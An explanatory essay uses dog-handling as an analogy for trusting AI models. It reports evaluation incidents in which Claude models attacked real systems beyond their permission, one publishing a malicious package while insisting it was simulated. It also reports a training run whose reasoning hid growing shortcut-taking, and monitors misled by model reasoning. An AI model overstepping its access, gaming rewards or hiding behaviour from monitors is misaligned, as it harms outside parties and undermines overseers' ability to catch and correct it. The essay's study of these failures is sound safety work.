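A handler's trust in a dog rests partly on their work together and on knowing that particular dog, and partly on what people know about dogs in general. People have lived with dogs for tens of thousands of years, so even a new owner has a fair idea of what dogs do. A dog's motives, such as food, play, fear and company, are few and mostly easy to see. A dog can also do only as much harm as one animal can do in one place.

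Language models have a much shorter history with people, and experience with one version may not prepare people for the next. Anthropic tested its models on simulated hacking exercises that they could not complete within the rules. Claude Sonnet 5 did something severely harmful in 12% of runs, Claude Mythos 5 in 82%, and its successor Mythos 5.1 in 33%. Anyone who expected Mythos 5 to behave like Sonnet 5 would have been badly wrong. These rates are probably far higher than in ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

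A model's motives, if that is the right word, are also harder to see than a dog's. It took an elaborate experiment to find that training had made OpenAI's o3 side more with its grader. An agent with access to email and a bank account can also do kinds of harm that a dog can't, and the same model may be used in millions of places. If it fails dangerously once in a million tasks, and ten million people each give it one task a day, it will fail dangerously about ten times a day.

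Copying has one great advantage, though. What testers learn about a model applies to every copy with the same weights, as long as the instructions and tools are similar, whereas testing one Labrador can't certify the rest. Testers can also return a copy to the same moment repeatedly, changing one detail each time. Oskar Pfungst, who worked out how Clever Hans got his answers, had only one horse and couldn't reset its memory.

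### When a model describes its own situation

Anthropic used this method to investigate four incidents in which Claude models got into real organisations' computer systems. The models were doing security exercises that required them to break into a practice target and find a hidden piece of text. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. None of the models pursued a goal beyond the exercise, and Anthropic found no attempt to conceal what they had done.

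In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. The model wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026), largely accepted this explanation. In September, Anthropic said it regretted making such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on what the model said it believed.

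The researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output that the model had received during the incident, one at a time and without the rest of the record. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so after only 1% of its actions. It could recognise the signs that the systems were real, but during the task it explained them away or ignored them.

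Next, the researchers reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to its plan, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. With these signs, it wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without them. Telling it outright that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package there, but in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead.

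Claude Opus 4.7, which attacked a real company in another of the incidents, responded to different things. It wrote that the company was real but assumed that the organisers had arranged for it to be part of the exercise. The researchers reran that incident too:

| What the researchers added | Reruns in which Opus 4.7 acted on the company's systems |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing that the business had existed for years | 67% |
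| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

In nearly all of the 23%, the model only read pages or data. So Opus 4.7 mostly stopped once it was clear that it had no permission, while Mythos 5 kept going despite strong hints that it might be doing real harm. The two models would have looked much the same to someone who had only watched the attacks. The researchers could tell them apart without looking inside either one, by changing the conditions as Pfungst did.

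Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90% of reruns when a reminder to leave all other systems alone was the last thing in its context, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since the reminder.

A model's written reasoning can mislead an automatic monitor as well as a person. Anthropic gave the record of the Mythos 5 incident to a monitor, which flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when it couldn't. The reasoning had led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. But in another incident, the monitor noticed the harm only when the model wrote about it in its reasoning. A monitor therefore probably needs to judge the actions twice, once with the reasoning and once without.

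### When training changes the signs

Mythos 5's reasoning misled people even though, as far as anyone knows, nobody had trained it to look innocent. Training can also make a model's written reasoning less informative. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts (ways to score well without doing the task as intended) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

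Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of the run, words to do with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. Yet features of the model's solutions that tend to go with shortcuts became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, then for every 100 at the start:

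| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have concluded that it was improving, when it was probably getting worse. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty was very likely the cause. It was a small run that didn't contribute to any released model, and the figures might differ in a larger one.

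Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Many dog trainers similarly advise against punishing a dog for growling, because it may then stop giving a warning while remaining just as likely to bite.

After the Anthropic incidents, it is sensible to check a model's account of its situation against other evidence. The Google run is a reason for developers also to avoid training on the signs they rely on, because an account that was once informative can stop being so. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research finding that monitoring can fail when a model's reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that make AI systems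 possible to monitor are weakening.

### The case for looking inside

Even perfectly accurate signs would cover only the situations that somebody had tried. Testers would also need about three million trials, all resembling real use, to find a dangerous failure that occurs once in a million tasks. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found only the four serious incidents. By that measure Claude's record looks excellent, but it was little help in predicting what Mythos 5 would do in an exercise it could not complete honestly.

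*Interpretability* research tries to work out what a neural network's internal activity represents. If it worked well, it could reveal a dangerous tendency before anything triggered it, without relying on what the model wrote about itself. Anthropic tried two such tools on the Mythos 5 incident. One turns the network's internal activity into a description in English. Of 234 actions for which the model's reasoning described its surroundings as simulated, the descriptions for 44 (19%) suggested that the surroundings were real. The other tool compares the activity with the activity that normally comes before a given word. It detected activity associated with words such as "perhaps" slightly more often when the model was writing that its surroundings were simulated (at 11.6% of positions in the text, compared with 8.2% in similar passages).

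Both results fit the suspicion that the model's confident statements didn't fully match its internal state, but Anthropic calls the results inconclusive. The tool that writes descriptions can make things up, and some of its output has an innocent explanation. When it describes the model as "building a justification for continuing", it may just be summarising the text the model is writing. The company still puts more trust in the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, because researchers have more experience of interpreting them. Wood similarly argues that a system's explanation of its decisions helps only if people have grounds to trust the explanation too.

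Wood notes that humans are opaque to one another and trust their colleagues without seeing into their minds. This is some reason to think people can trust AI systems without looking inside them, and so is the fact that Anthropic's experiments on behaviour revealed more about Mythos 5 than its interpretability tools did. But patients who trust a surgeon rely on more than the surgeon's record. Surgeons have passed exams and worked for years under supervision, they can lose their careers, and they operate on one patient at a time. They also share a human nature with the people who judge them, so a surgeon who has behaved well in a thousand operations is unlikely to do something bizarre in the next.

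Familiarity can also lead people to choose the wrong system. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. One version's training included some tasks the company had made impossible, which rewarded the model only for accepting that it had failed. The other version's training left out these tasks and discouraged unnecessary questions. Employees who tried both found the second much more usable, and safety tests showed only a small difference, so the company released that one. It now thinks leaving out the impossible tasks was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's bad behaviour. In Malle and Ullman's terms, the employees' experience was a good guide to performance trust but a poor one to moral trust.

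The more harm misplaced trust in a system could cause, the more inspection the system needs. Wood accepts that simple guidelines are enough for systems that can do little harm, and an assistant that only suggests restaurants can probably earn its user's trust by suggesting good ones. An agent that controls bank accounts or weapons needs closer examination. Until interpretability tools are more reliable, they should be only one of several sources of evidence in that examination.

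Someone other than the user can examine the agent. Anthropic has agreed to let METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, investigate the four incidents for at least eight weeks, with wide access to records and permission for employees to share confidential information. Most users will never read such records, so they will have to decide whether to trust the investigators, whose methods and past findings they can compare.
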